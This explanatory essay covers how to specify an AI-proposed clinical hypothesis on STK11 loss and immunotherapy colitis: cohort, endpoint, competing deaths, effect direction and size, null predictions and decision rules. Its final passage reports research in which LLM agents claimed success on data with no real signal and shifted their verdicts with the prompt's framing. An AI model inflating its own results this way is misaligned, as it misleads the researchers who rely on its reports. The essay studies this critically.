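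The date of the test also matters. If the cohort accepts results from any date, a patient tested in month six must have lived to month six, while those who died in month two never get a result. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. Requiring a test result from before the first dose avoids it here.

Finally, the template needs a place for covariates, the other traits that the analysis must take into account, because STK11 mutations occur alongside other mutations. *Time-Varying Hazard Patterns and Co-Mutation Profiles of KRAS G12C and G12D* (2026) found that tumours with the KRAS variant G12C had more mutations in STK11 and in another gene, KEAP1, than tumours with the variant G12D. A plain comparison of patients with and without STK11 loss is therefore partly a comparison of KRAS variants. Without a place for covariates, the form would list one gene as the predictor when the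 data involve three.

### The endpoint

Chu and colleagues counted a patient as having colitis if any of three diagnosis codes from the international ICD-10 list appeared after the first dose. The codes were K50 (Crohn's disease), K51 (ulcerative colitis) and K52 (other non-infectious inflammation of the gut). By this rule, 11.2% of the patients developed colitis. The codes don't show whether the drug caused the inflammation or how severe it was, so the rule can't identify the grade 3 cases that H1 is about.

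In *A Clinically Grounded Rule-Based Phenotyping Framework for Identifying Immune-Related Adverse Events*, Alekhina, Mooney and colleagues (2026) tried to infer severity from how doctors treated patients. They searched the records of 14,659 patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer for people whose checkpoint inhibitor had been interrupted or stopped, who took steroids or a similar drug around that time, and who had a bowel-related code within 90 days of the first such drug. Only 58 patients (0.40%) met all the conditions.

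The two rates differ 28-fold, and the definitions explain only part of that. Chu and colleagues counted mild cases and included people with melanoma. In their study, 14% of patients had at some point taken the riskier combination of drugs, compared with about 4% in the other study. Alekhina and colleagues suspect that they missed some patients because of gaps in the records.

However, each definition counts some patients that the other misses. Only Chu and colleagues' rule counts a patient with a K52 code whose mild diarrhoea passes without steroids. If a patient's chart has only a code for diarrhoea, but the patient stops the drug and takes prednisone, only Alekhina and colleagues' rule counts them.

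Researchers who read the charts still need a stand-in for the grade, which usually comes from the US National Cancer Institute's scale of 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The polygenic risk study treated colitis as grade 3 or worse if the patient was admitted to hospital for it or had to stop the drug permanently. *Clinical, Endoscopic, and Histological Characteristics of Severe Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor-Induced Colitis* required grade 3 or 4, a hospital admission and treatment to suppress the immune system. But a doctor may admit a frail patient with grade 2 symptoms and send a fitter one home with grade 3. Each rule would misclassify at least one of them.

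Stricter case definitions include fewer false cases but miss more true ones. *Validity of Diagnostic Algorithms for Inflammatory Bowel Disease* compared 11 definitions in Japanese hospital claims. Of the patients identified by a diagnosis code alone, 84.2% had the disease (the positive predictive value). Also requiring a prescription and a diagnostic examination raised this value to 96.8% but found only 26.9% of true cases. A code plus a prescription was the best compromise, with a positive predictive value of 94.8% and 75.6% of true cases found.

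Language models can read the doctors' notes instead, but they tend to make the opposite mistake and report too many events. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a comparison in which a model found about 95% of immune side effects and correctly cleared about 94% of the encounters without one. Yet only about 15% of its positive findings were right, because the events were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them. In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an older model, on records from several institutions. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* notes that the model also reported too many events in that study.

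False alarms would be a particular problem for H1. Suppose severe colitis truly affects 4% of patients with STK11 loss and 2% of the others. A model with 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity would flag about 9.6% and 7.8%, so a real doubling of the risk would look like an increase of less than a quarter. Newer work is more encouraging. In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026) compared 12 open models with 20 published code-based rules for detecting scarring or inflammation of the lungs, another side effect of these drugs. The models offered a better trade-off between how many patients they flagged and how often they were right.

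### Patients who die first

A patient who dies in month three can't develop colitis in month five, so death is a competing event. In Chu and colleagues' study, 26.9% of patients had a competing event of some kind, more than twice as many as had colitis. This is a serious problem for H1 because *Time-Varying Hazard Patterns and Co-Mutation Profiles of KRAS G12C and G12D* links STK11 mutations to poorer outcomes.

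Suppose patients develop colitis at a constant monthly rate *c* and die without it at a constant monthly rate *d*. The share who have had colitis by month *t* is

$$F(t) = \frac{c}{c+d}\left(1 - e^{-(c+d)t}\right).$$

Suppose the colitis rate *c* is 0.5% a month in both groups, so STK11 loss has no effect on the bowel, and the death rate *d* is 8% a month with STK11 loss and 3% without. After 12 months, 3.8% of patients with STK11 loss and 4.9% of those without it have had colitis. The mutation seems to protect the bowel only because more of the patients who have it die before they can develop colitis.

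"Risk" in H1 could mean this share or the rate among patients who are still alive, which is the same in both groups here. Doctors planning care for a whole clinic may want the share, while a biologist interested in the mechanism will usually want the rate. The endpoint field has to specify which one is meant and what counts as a competing event. Chu and colleagues counted stopping treatment as one, which is debatable because a patient who has stopped can still get colitis.

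### Two versions of H1

With these choices in place, H1 can become at least two different studies:

| Field | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Advanced non-small cell lung cancer, any KRAS mutation, at least one dose of any checkpoint inhibitor | Advanced non-small cell lung cancer, KRAS G12C, pembrolizumab as part of the first treatment |
| Index date | First dose | First dose |
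| Baseline period | No colitis code at any earlier time | At least 12 months of earlier records, with no colitis code in them |
| Predictor | Any STK11 mutation that the laboratory calls harmful | Deletion of STK11, or a mutation that cuts the protein short |
| Comparison | Same kind of patient, tested, no such mutation | Same kind of patient, tested, no such mutation |
| Endpoint | Hospital admission with code K50, K51 or K52 | Grade 3 or worse colitis in the doctor's notes, with infection ruled out |
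| Follow-up window | 12 months from the first dose | From the first dose to 90 days after the last |
| Competing event | Death | Death |
| Unit of analysis | Patient | Patient |

A woman with a G12D mutation starts nivolumab, another PD-1 drug, after chemotherapy has failed, and is hospitalized with coded colitis in month four. She is a case in the broad version but isn't in the narrow cohort. A man with a G12C mutation who develops grade 3 colitis after 14 months on pembrolizumab is a case in the narrow version. In the broad version he counts as a non-case, because his window closed in month 12.

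An oncologist could defend either the broad definition, which has more patients, or the narrow one, which is closer to the biology. Running both and reporting whichever gives a significant result would be p-hacking, so the template should name one as the main definition and list any other as a secondary check.

### Borrowing from trials: target trial emulation, HARPER and TARGET

Epidemiologists have long had to name the population, predictors and endpoint for questions that people wrote, and their protocols are the best models for these parts of the template. Many now use target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol of a hypothetical randomised trial that would answer their question and then imitate it as closely as their observational data allow. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* credits the framework to Miguel Hernán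 and James Robins.

The exercise helps because events in a trial happen in the right order almost automatically. The investigators check that a patient is eligible, assign the treatment and start follow-up on the same day. In an observational study, these steps can be months apart without anyone noticing, as with the patient who has to live to month six to get a test result.

Nobody can assign a mutation, so H1 doesn't fit the framework as written. The stronger version, that STK11 loss makes the drugs more dangerous, fits much better:

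| Part of the protocol | Hypothetical trial | Imitation in hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with untreated advanced KRAS-mutated lung cancer and a known STK11 status | The same, from codes and from sequencing reports that predate treatment |
| Treatments | Chemotherapy with or without a PD-1 drug | First treatment that the patient actually received |
| Assignment | By lot | By the doctor's choice, with adjustment for traits that influenced it |
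| Follow-up | 12 months from assignment | 12 months from the first dose of either treatment |
| Outcome | Grade 3 or worse colitis, graded by investigators | Hospital admission for colitis, with steroids |
| Contrast | Extra colitis due to the PD-1 drug, with STK11 loss and without it | The same |

The third row is the weak one because doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records may not fully capture. Emulation prevents design errors, but it can't randomly assign treatments.

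TARGET, a reporting guideline from 2025, builds on this framework. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* explains that its 21 items require researchers to specify each part of the hypothetical trial and how they mapped it onto their data, much as the table does. The guideline addresses a gap in reporting, as a review of 200 emulations found that they often left out necessary details. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that the journal *PLOS Medicine* now asks that such studies follow it. A complete checklist does not prove that a study is good, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using TARGET to score quality.

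Researchers use TARGET when they write up a study. HARPER is a template for the protocol, so it comes before the results and is closer to a preregistration. Wang, Pottegård and colleagues (2022) set it out in *HARmonized Protocol Template to Enhance Reproducibility of hypothesis evaluating real‐world evidence studies*. Two professional societies in drug safety and health economics developed it, with members from the European and US drug regulators. It covers the index date, inclusion and exclusion rules, exposure, outcome, follow-up and covariates. It also separates each rule from the period in which to assess it. PICO lacks this detail, which would settle how far back to look for colitis.

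Researchers can check whether such fields are complete by rebuilding a cohort from them. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* describes how researchers rebuilt the cohorts of published studies and compared their size, patient traits and outcome rates with the originals. A template for AI-proposed hypotheses could be tested the same way. Two analysts working independently would each build the cohort from the fields alone, and any patient who appears in only one cohort would point to a gap in the fields.

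### How well models write the fields

In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026) turned parts of HARPER into nine questions about a study's design, from the index date to the covariates. They asked language models these questions about 46 real drug-study protocols and compared the answers with what experts had extracted. GPT-4o did well on one set of European protocols, with a median relevance of 4 out of 5 on eight of the nine questions.

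The models were much worse at turning words into codes. Their best agreement with the protocols was 28.6%, for a system of drug codes, and agreement was poor for ICD, the system that contains K52. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since two competent teams can choose different codes for colitis. The models were also old (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two small medical models that did even worse). But a form can look finished while its codes are wrong, so Zhang and colleagues' advice to take codes from curated dictionaries and check them with rules is sensible for any model.

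*From study design to executable code* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents THESEUS, a system in which a language model reads a prose description of a study and fills in a JSON form. The form has four parts: the study period, the follow-up window, the method of adjusting for differences between groups, and the statistical model. A person reviews the form. A fixed program, not the language model, then converts it into an analysis script, so the same form always produces the same script.

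The team tested eight models on 30 published studies, half from OHDSI, a research network whose members store records in a common format, and half from elsewhere. On the main analyses, the models' average accuracy was 93% to 97% for the OHDSI studies and 82% to 95% for the others. The models had the most trouble with the follow-up window, which the best models got right in 14 of the 15 non-OHDSI studies and the weakest in 8. When the text also included secondary analyses, even the best model, GPT-5.5, added about one wrong setting for every two non-OHDSI studies.

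These are good results on a fairly easy task. The researchers had already picked out the relevant passages and chose outside studies that stated their follow-up window. They also didn't test whether the models could define the cohort. High accuracy at copying a window doesn't show how well a model would choose one for H1.

Human experts seem to spend their effort on these fields. In *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), experts corrected study plans from an AI system for three prediction tasks. About a quarter of the 19 corrections concerned study design and methods, and these mainly refined the outcome definitions, the inclusion and exclusion rules and the fit with the dataset.

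### Where the translation fails

A well-written field can still require data that the database doesn't have. Chu and colleagues couldn't exclude patients whose cancer had spread to the colon, because their data didn't record spread. None of their 44 candidate predictors is a tumour mutation, either. A model that had to test H1 on those variables could only refuse, invent a column or use something else without disclosing it.

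*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to be able to refuse a study that the database can't support. The system first builds a profile of the database that lists every table and field, what each one means and which dates go with it. A language model turns the research question into a formal specification, and a program rejects any specification that names a missing field or uses a field in a role that the profile doesn't support. After a rejection, the system repairs the specification, falls back on a simpler analysis or reports that the study isn't feasible.

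The team tested ProCARE on 36 tasks, made from 12 questions at three levels of detail, using the records of 1,295 liver cancer patients. Its code ran in 92% of tasks, slightly more often than that of the coding agents Codex (89%) and Claude Code (86%). The gap was wider in the reports, where 6% of ProCARE's factual claims lacked support, compared with 14% for Codex and 16% for Claude Code. When the team removed the profile, the share of code that ran fell to 18%, mostly because the model invented fields or joined tables incorrectly.

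More detailed prompts also reduced unsupported claims, from 9% when the prompt gave only a goal to 3% when it spelled out the method. In a separate comparison, Gemini 3 Pro's plans scored 0.51 out of 1 for fit with the database when it worked directly, and 0.82 when it also had to produce a study specification. This is evidence for templates, but the scorers worked from specifications, so a system that wrote one had an advantage. Fan and colleagues state that passing their checks doesn't make a study's conclusions valid.

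An error in time order is harder to spot because the code still runs. Suppose a doctor orders pembrolizumab on 1 March, the patient develops colitis on 10 March, and the first infusion is on 20 March. If the program reads the table of orders, it records colitis as a side effect of a drug the patient hadn't yet received. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the difference between ordering and giving a drug in *VirtualTrialHarness* as an example of what a model can't learn from table names. At the Mayo Clinic, where they work, the core of the record system alone has more than 150 tables.

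Their system gives the model short written procedures on such local conventions when it needs them. They tested it on 24 study protocols, each set in four artificial databases, and counted a run as correct only if five linked outputs, including the list of patients and their index dates, matched a reference. In the three harder databases, 95.1% of runs were correct after the model received one clarification. Only 60.4% were correct when the model had to search for the same procedures itself. With only a description of the tables, or with ordinary documentation, none of the 144 runs was correct.

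Two rival systems, which the team adapted to the largest database, show that code running successfully is weak evidence that the cohort is correct. One of them, HealthFlow, ran successfully in 41 of 48 attempts but produced a fully correct cohort in only one. In 23 attempts it returned an empty cohort, although suitable patients existed. Li and colleagues compare patient lists as well as totals because a cohort of the right size can contain the wrong people, and that error is harder to notice than an empty cohort.

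The 95.1% comes from artificial databases for which the team had also written the procedures. On 13 real requests at the Mayo Clinic, the system found 60.7% of the tables that human analysts had used, up from 26.6% without the procedures. Across all four databases, the clarification turned 19 wrong runs into correct ones but also 11 correct runs into wrong ones, so a change to one field is a reason to recheck all the others.

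Units of analysis often get mixed up because of how tables identify people. One table may have a row per patient, another a row per visit and a third a row per dose. If a program joins them carelessly, it counts a patient with ten infusions and one episode of colitis as ten cases. Li and colleagues traced some of the wrong cohorts to errors in linking patient identities. ProCARE's formal specification has a field for the unit of analysis. When Fan and colleagues removed the specification, only 34% of the code ran, and missing units and time anchors were among the main faults.

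The last kind of failure is a measure that doesn't capture the idea. No program can detect it, because every field may be valid. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (Vossler, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a San Francisco hospital that wanted a model to read patient charts and suggest why some stays were long. The first instruction was to find "operational factors" that led to a prolonged stay. Almost every part of the problem was underspecified, including which patients to study, which notes to read and what would make a suggested factor correct.

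The team first told the model to look for factors that added a minimum number of hours, then wrote detailed rules for factors that interact. The model's reasoning became more systematic but still didn't match how the clinicians judged cases. The team realised only after repeated discussions that they cared about patient flow, meaning how smoothly a patient moves through each step of care, rather than total length of stay. In a second project, on patients who returned within 30 days, they narrowed the population from all unplanned readmissions to four groups of diagnoses, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge the rest.

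On new cases, the final system's ratings were within one point of the experts' on a five-point scale 76.7% of the time for length of stay and 71.0% of the time for readmissions. The experts agreed with one another about as often. However, they could see the model's reasoning when they gave their ratings, which may have moved their ratings closer to the model's.

H1 could have the same problem. Grade 3 colitis is a reasonable endpoint if the concern is damage to the bowel. But if an oncologist mainly fears that patients will lose a drug that is keeping them alive, a better endpoint is permanently stopping treatment because of colitis, which can also happen after a milder episode.

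## Stating the expected direction, the size of the effect and the possibility of no effect

A template that fixes the population, predictor and endpoint must also record which result the hypothesis predicts. "STK11 loss is related to severe colitis" fits both a doubling and a halving of the risk. H1 is that STK11 loss raises the risk, so a fall in the risk would count against it. Adding a direction takes only a word and makes a claim easier to refute.

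### How often a guessed direction is right

Correctly predicting an effect's direction is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than it seems, at least in observational data. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) argues that everything in the social sciences correlates with everything else to some extent, because the same genes, families and circumstances influence many traits. He calls these real but mostly uninteresting correlations the "crud factor".

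Meehl's main example is a questionnaire that 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota answered in 1966. He and his colleague David Lykken compared 45 variables with one another, including family size, hobbies and career plans. Of the 990 pairs, 92% had a statistically significant relationship. Students differed even between branches of the same church. In one Lutheran synod, 5.9% of them had no siblings, compared with 3.4% in another. With so many students, these differences are unlikely to be flukes, but often nobody knows what causes them.

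Meehl then imagines a psychologist who draws a theory from one pot and two variables from another, and declares for no reason that the theory predicts a positive correlation between them. Suppose that correlations in the field average 0.30, ignoring their sign. The psychologist splits the subjects into a high half and a low half on one variable and compares their scores on the other. The halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart on the variable used for the split, so they differ by about 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations on the other. With 37 people in each half, which Meehl found to be typical, a test has about a 64% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The declared direction is right half the time, so

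$$P(\text{pass}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.64 = 0.32.$$

A theory with no connection to the facts passes a test of its predicted direction about one time in three, more often than the 5% researchers usually assume. If correlations average 0.40, it passes 43% of the time. As the sample grows, the test detects almost every difference, and the chance of passing approaches 50%.

A researcher with some common sense can guess the direction of an effect correctly more than half the time, even with a worthless theory, because good traits tend to go together, as do symptoms of illness. Medical papers contain plenty of this background knowledge, so a language model trained on them might correctly predict that very sick patients will have more complications, but attribute the complications to an unrelated mechanism.

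Testing on new data doesn't fully solve the problem. Meehl describes a "nightmare" in which researchers run a small pilot study of every theory, drop those where the trend goes the wrong way, and test the rest on huge samples. All the remaining theories would pass, even if none were true. A similar problem arises when a model reads one hospital's records before it picks a direction. Data from a second hospital can show that the pattern wasn't a fluke, but a small, real correlation that has some other cause would appear there too.

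The argument applies to correlational data. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the treatment has no systematic link to people's existing traits. Meehl's figures also come from questionnaires and personality tests, and he says only that the same is "arguably" true of biology. Correlations between tumour mutations and side effects may be much weaker than 0.30. Still, H1 is observational, and STK11 mutations occur alongside other mutations that could themselves produce a difference in colitis.

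### What a stated size adds

Meehl contrasts theories that predict only a direction with the stronger theories of physics and chemistry, which predict numbers. More precise measurements make it harder for a numerical prediction to pass a test, whereas larger samples make it easier for a directional one. Biomedical hypotheses can rarely predict an exact number, but they can give a range.

To see how much a range helps, suppose that researchers pair mutations with side effects at random and work out the risk ratio for each pair, meaning the risk with the mutation divided by the risk without it. Suppose that about two thirds of the true ratios lie between 0.67 and 1.5, and that their logarithms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. The chance that a study's estimate *R* falls between *a* and *b* is then

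$$P(a < R < b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln b}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln a}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. In a very large study, *s* is 0.4. A study with about 22 cases of the side effect in each group adds random error with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so *s* becomes √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The table compares these random claims with a correct claim whose true ratio is 2.

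| Predicted risk ratio | Random claim, very large study | Random claim, 22 cases per group | Correct claim, 22 cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| At least 1.5 | 16% | 21% | 83% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 15% | 19% | 74% |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 5% | 6% | 26% |

In the smaller study, a correct claim is about twice as likely as a random one to pass when it predicts only a direction, and about four times as likely when it predicts a ratio of at least 1.5. Most of the benefit comes from this lower limit, because ratios above 3 are rare. Narrowing the range to 1.8 to 2.2 hardly increases the correct claim's advantage over a random one, and the correct claim would then fail about three times out of four. A very narrow range is useful only if the study can measure the effect precisely.

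The size field also has to specify the scale, such as relative or absolute risk. At the rates of severe colitis given in the last section, doubling the risk adds 1.3 cases per 100 patients on a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug, but 13.6 per 100 patients who also take a CTLA-4 drug. "Doubles the risk" and "adds two cases per 100 patients" are therefore different predictions, even if they match in one hospital.

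Current models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changes, and asked five recent models to predict the new scores. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 76% and Kimi K3, the weakest, 69%. All five underestimated large changes in score. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5.

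Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models overestimated effects in social science experiments, so simply scaling up the models' predicted sizes would not reliably correct for underestimates. *Searching for What Matters*, which counts a size as correct if it is within 10% of the true effect, also found that systems often identified a relevant variable but got the form of the relationship wrong. A template should therefore require the source of each predicted size, such as an earlier study, a calculation or the model's own guess.

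### One-sided and two-sided tests

The predicted direction also affects the choice of statistical test. Suppose that 20 of 500 patients with STK11 loss develop severe colitis, compared with 10 of 500 patients without it. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction. If STK11 loss had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6.4% of the time, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value to 0.032 and makes the same result significant.

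A one-sided test at the 5% level is fair only if someone recorded the direction before seeing the data. An analyst who picks the favourable side afterwards has a 10% chance of a false positive, 5% for each side.

A one-sided test for an increase also cannot detect a decrease, however large. If the numbers were reversed, with 10 cases among patients with STK11 loss and 20 among the others, the p-value would be 0.97. Doctors would want to know if STK11 loss protected patients, so a two-sided test suits H1 better. The template can still record "increase" and count a result as support only if it is both significant and in that direction. If STK11 loss has no effect, about 2.5% of results will meet both conditions.

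### When the direction reverses

Sometimes every subgroup shows one direction while the whole population shows the opposite. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. These invented figures for severe colitis show how it could affect H1:

| Treatment | With STK11 loss | Without STK11 loss |
|---|---|---|
| PD-1 drug only | 18 of 900 (2%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| PD-1 and CTLA-4 drugs | 16 of 100 (16%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
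| All patients | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |

Patients with STK11 loss have a higher rate of colitis than patients without it on either treatment, but about half the rate overall. This reversal happens because half of the patients without STK11 loss take the riskier combination, compared with a tenth of those with it. The risk ratio is 0.52 for all patients together but about 1.5 with the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares patients within each treatment group and then combines the results. Someone could therefore use this table to confirm or refute H1 by choosing which ratio to report.

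For H1, the comparison within treatment groups is better, because doctors chose the drugs and the drugs themselves cause colitis. But splitting patients into subgroups isn't always right. If STK11 loss causes colitis by raising some immune signal, comparing only patients with the same level of that signal would hide the effect. Readers can't tell from the figures alone which comparison is right, so the direction field should include the comparison it refers to. *Searching for What Matters* includes reversals of this kind among the effects it plants in artificial data for systems to find.

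### Why models rarely predict no effect

A hypothesis can also predict no effect. Most studies have a statistical null hypothesis, such as "there is no difference in deaths between the two treatments", which the researchers usually hope to reject. With a substantive null hypothesis, the researchers expect no effect where others would expect one. For example, they might predict that bilingual people do no better on tests of mental control than other people of the same social and economic background.

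Bao and colleagues counted substantive nulls in their study of how scientists rate AI-proposed hypotheses. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each one, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses and wrote a summary of the background and the open question. The team discarded summaries that came too close to the authors' answer and gave the rest to 26 language models, asking each to propose as many hypotheses as the authors had.

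The team emailed each author five of the resulting hypotheses and asked them to rate how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they would be to pursue it. After removing careless and incomplete responses, the team had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

The count of nulls doesn't depend on those ratings. A text classifier searched the hypotheses for claims of no effect, no difference or no relationship. Authors had proposed at least one null in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In a further sample of 10,000 papers, the authors' rate was 1.03%, while the rates of the 18 models compared ranged from 0.01% for o1, o3-mini and OpenAI's Deep Research to 0.33% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the authors had proposed a null, the models were more likely than usual to propose one too, but in 90.6% of these cases none of them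 did.

One puzzle in the study was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over a period such as six months affects their feelings about the opposing party. The study's own hypothesis was no change, because hostility between parties comes from stable identities that a short-term change in feeds can't shift. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted a reduction among weak partisans and an increase among strong ones. Gemma 3 12B proposed a null for another puzzle, in which earlier studies disagreed about whether gut bacteria lengthen or shorten the lives of fruit flies. It suggested that the bacteria do neither once the flies take in the same nutrients.

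The gap between humans and models is consistent, but its size is uncertain. The classifier was wrong on 0.5% of test examples, which is more than half the rate at which it flagged human hypotheses. It can't be raising false alarms that often on the models' hypotheses, since it flagged only one response in 10,000 from some models. But false alarms may be more common on human hypotheses, because people may phrase things differently. The manual checks covered generated examples and sentences from abstracts.

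A more serious problem is that the human authors wrote their preprints after doing the research, while the models had no results to look at. Some authors may therefore have "predicted" no effect because they had already found none, which would be HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors could draw on preliminary results.

The 26 models are also old, all dating from 2025 or earlier. They include GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and two research agents, at least one of which searches the web. None is from Anthropic. Nobody seems to have repeated the count with models from 2026. Bansal and colleagues did test 2026 models, but asked them to predict the results of given experiments, which doesn't show how often the models would propose a null themselves.

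### Explanations for the missing nulls

Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Scientists tend to leave negative results unpublished, so models learn mostly from reports of effects that exist. The team didn't test this explanation directly. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related experiment, in which models would receive the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each one's chance of success. If the models have absorbed the bias, they should overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. The paper gives no results for this experiment.

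The team tested whether the models proposed fewer nulls than humans because they had too little information. Giving them a paper's whole introduction, with or without its review of related work, didn't systematically change how often they proposed nulls. The gap also persisted for journal articles published in 2026 that had no preprint, where humans proposed nulls in about 1.0% of cases and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

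Another possibility is that training models to please users makes them less likely to predict that an idea won't work. Bao and colleagues compared three models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. After training, Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer nulls and Ministral-3B 91% fewer, while OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. The team concludes that there is no consistent pattern. But the two large drops suggest that this training suppresses nulls in some models, although three models are too few to settle the question.

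The prompt may also have contributed. The team asked the models for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" and didn't mention predictions of no effect. Journals publish few null results, so a model that avoided predicting them could have been following the instructions. The team varied the information it gave the models but didn't report trying a different request.

The same study found that, across 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with a null statement rose until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then fell. Language polishing alone probably isn't the cause, because the share of null statements didn't change when an AI model polished 100,000 older abstracts. Abstracts can't show whether researchers now propose fewer nulls, find fewer or report fewer, so the link to AI-proposed hypotheses remains a guess.

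### Whether a "no effect" option would help

A template could offer "no effect" as one of the answers in its direction field. This is easy to try, but nobody appears to have tested whether it makes models propose substantive null hypotheses more often. Even the direction field in *Searching for What Matters* accepts only positive, negative and mixed effects.

The closest test is in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), which gives a model three versions of an experiment's conclusion and asks it to pick the true one. For example, the options might be that housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or have no relationship with it. The model can choose "no relationship", but someone else chose the question and wrote the options.

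Models can write null hypotheses when asked. Bao and colleagues had o3-mini write 1,000 of them to train their classifier, although the same model almost never proposed one in the main study. They still doubt that prompting would be enough to change this, because telling AI judges to use extreme scores barely widened the range of their ratings. That experiment tested ratings, however, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model had to consider "no effect" every time it proposed a hypothesis.

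Getting nulls that are worth testing is harder. A model could meet any quota with claims like "shoe size has no effect on colitis", so the template should also ask what effect others expect and where that expectation comes from. For instance, a model could propose that among patients with STK11 loss, adding a CTLA-4 drug to a PD-1 drug causes no more severe colitis than the PD-1 drug alone. This would contradict the large difference between the treatments in earlier trials. "STK11 loss has no effect on colitis" would be a weaker choice, because H1 is novel and few people expect an effect.

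A prediction of no effect should also state how small an effect must be to count as none. If Meehl is right that observational correlations are almost never exactly zero, a large enough study will refute any claim of literally no effect. Bao and colleagues set such limits for their own null results. For example, they claim that scientists who have done more AI-related research are no more or less willing to pursue AI-proposed hypotheses, and they set the limit for a negligible effect at 0.19 points on a nine-point scale. The 90% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.03 to 0.02, well inside that limit.

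### When to leave the direction open

In early exploratory work, researchers may have no good reason to expect either direction. Biologists who screen thousands of genes for any link to a side effect, for example, don't need a prediction for each gene. If a template requires one, a model will guess, as it would with H1's missing time window. Guesses are least useful for small effects. Many of the changes Bansal and colleagues tested had so little effect that the direction could depend on the choice of training and test data.

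When a hypothesis doesn't predict a direction, the template can accept "not predicted" and label the hypothesis exploratory. Researchers would then use a two-sided test and treat any direction they find as a new hypothesis. Without the label, a model could avoid being wrong about direction by choosing "not predicted" every time.

Other relationships have no single direction. Both too little and too much of a vitamin can be harmful, so the harm first falls and then rises with the dose. "Mixed" is a reasonable entry here if it includes the point where the direction changes, but otherwise it is no more informative than "is related to".

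### Direction and size for H1

H1 already has a direction, but "significantly increased risk" gives no size. With the missing details, the new fields could look like this:

| Field | Entry for H1 |
|---|---|
| Direction | Increase |
| Comparison | Patients on the same checkpoint inhibitor or combination |
| Measure | Monthly rate of severe colitis among patients still alive and free of it, with STK11 loss divided by without |
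| Expected size | A ratio of 1.5 to 3 |
| Source of the size | An assumption made for this example |
| Test | Two-sided |

The measure is a rate among surviving patients so that earlier deaths don't hide a biological effect. Gemini didn't propose an effect size, and letters about imaginary patients aren't a trustworthy basis for one. An oncologist would need to replace the assumed range with one based on real patients, and the decision rule would still need a threshold below which the ratio would count against H1.

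## Stating in advance which result would refute the claim

Suppose a hospital tests H1 and finds that patients with STK11 loss develop severe colitis at 1.3 times the rate of other patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.1 (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well). An oncologist who believes H1 can correctly point out that the rate was higher, as predicted, and that a doubling fits the data, while a sceptic can also correctly point out that the difference isn't statistically significant and that no effect fits the data too. They disagree because the template fixed the population, the variables and the direction, but nobody set a decision rule, which states in advance what a result like this would mean.

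*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) found the same problem in AI agents that judge their own results. Four agents each received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to conclude whether their own model would forecast returns better than the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, no predictor had any connection with the returns. The agents still announced success in 16% to 44% of these, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Their standards also shifted with the wording of the task. In a separate experiment on identical data, GPT-6.1 Terra announced success 34% of the time when told that success was very unlikely, and 87% when told of encouraging earlier research.

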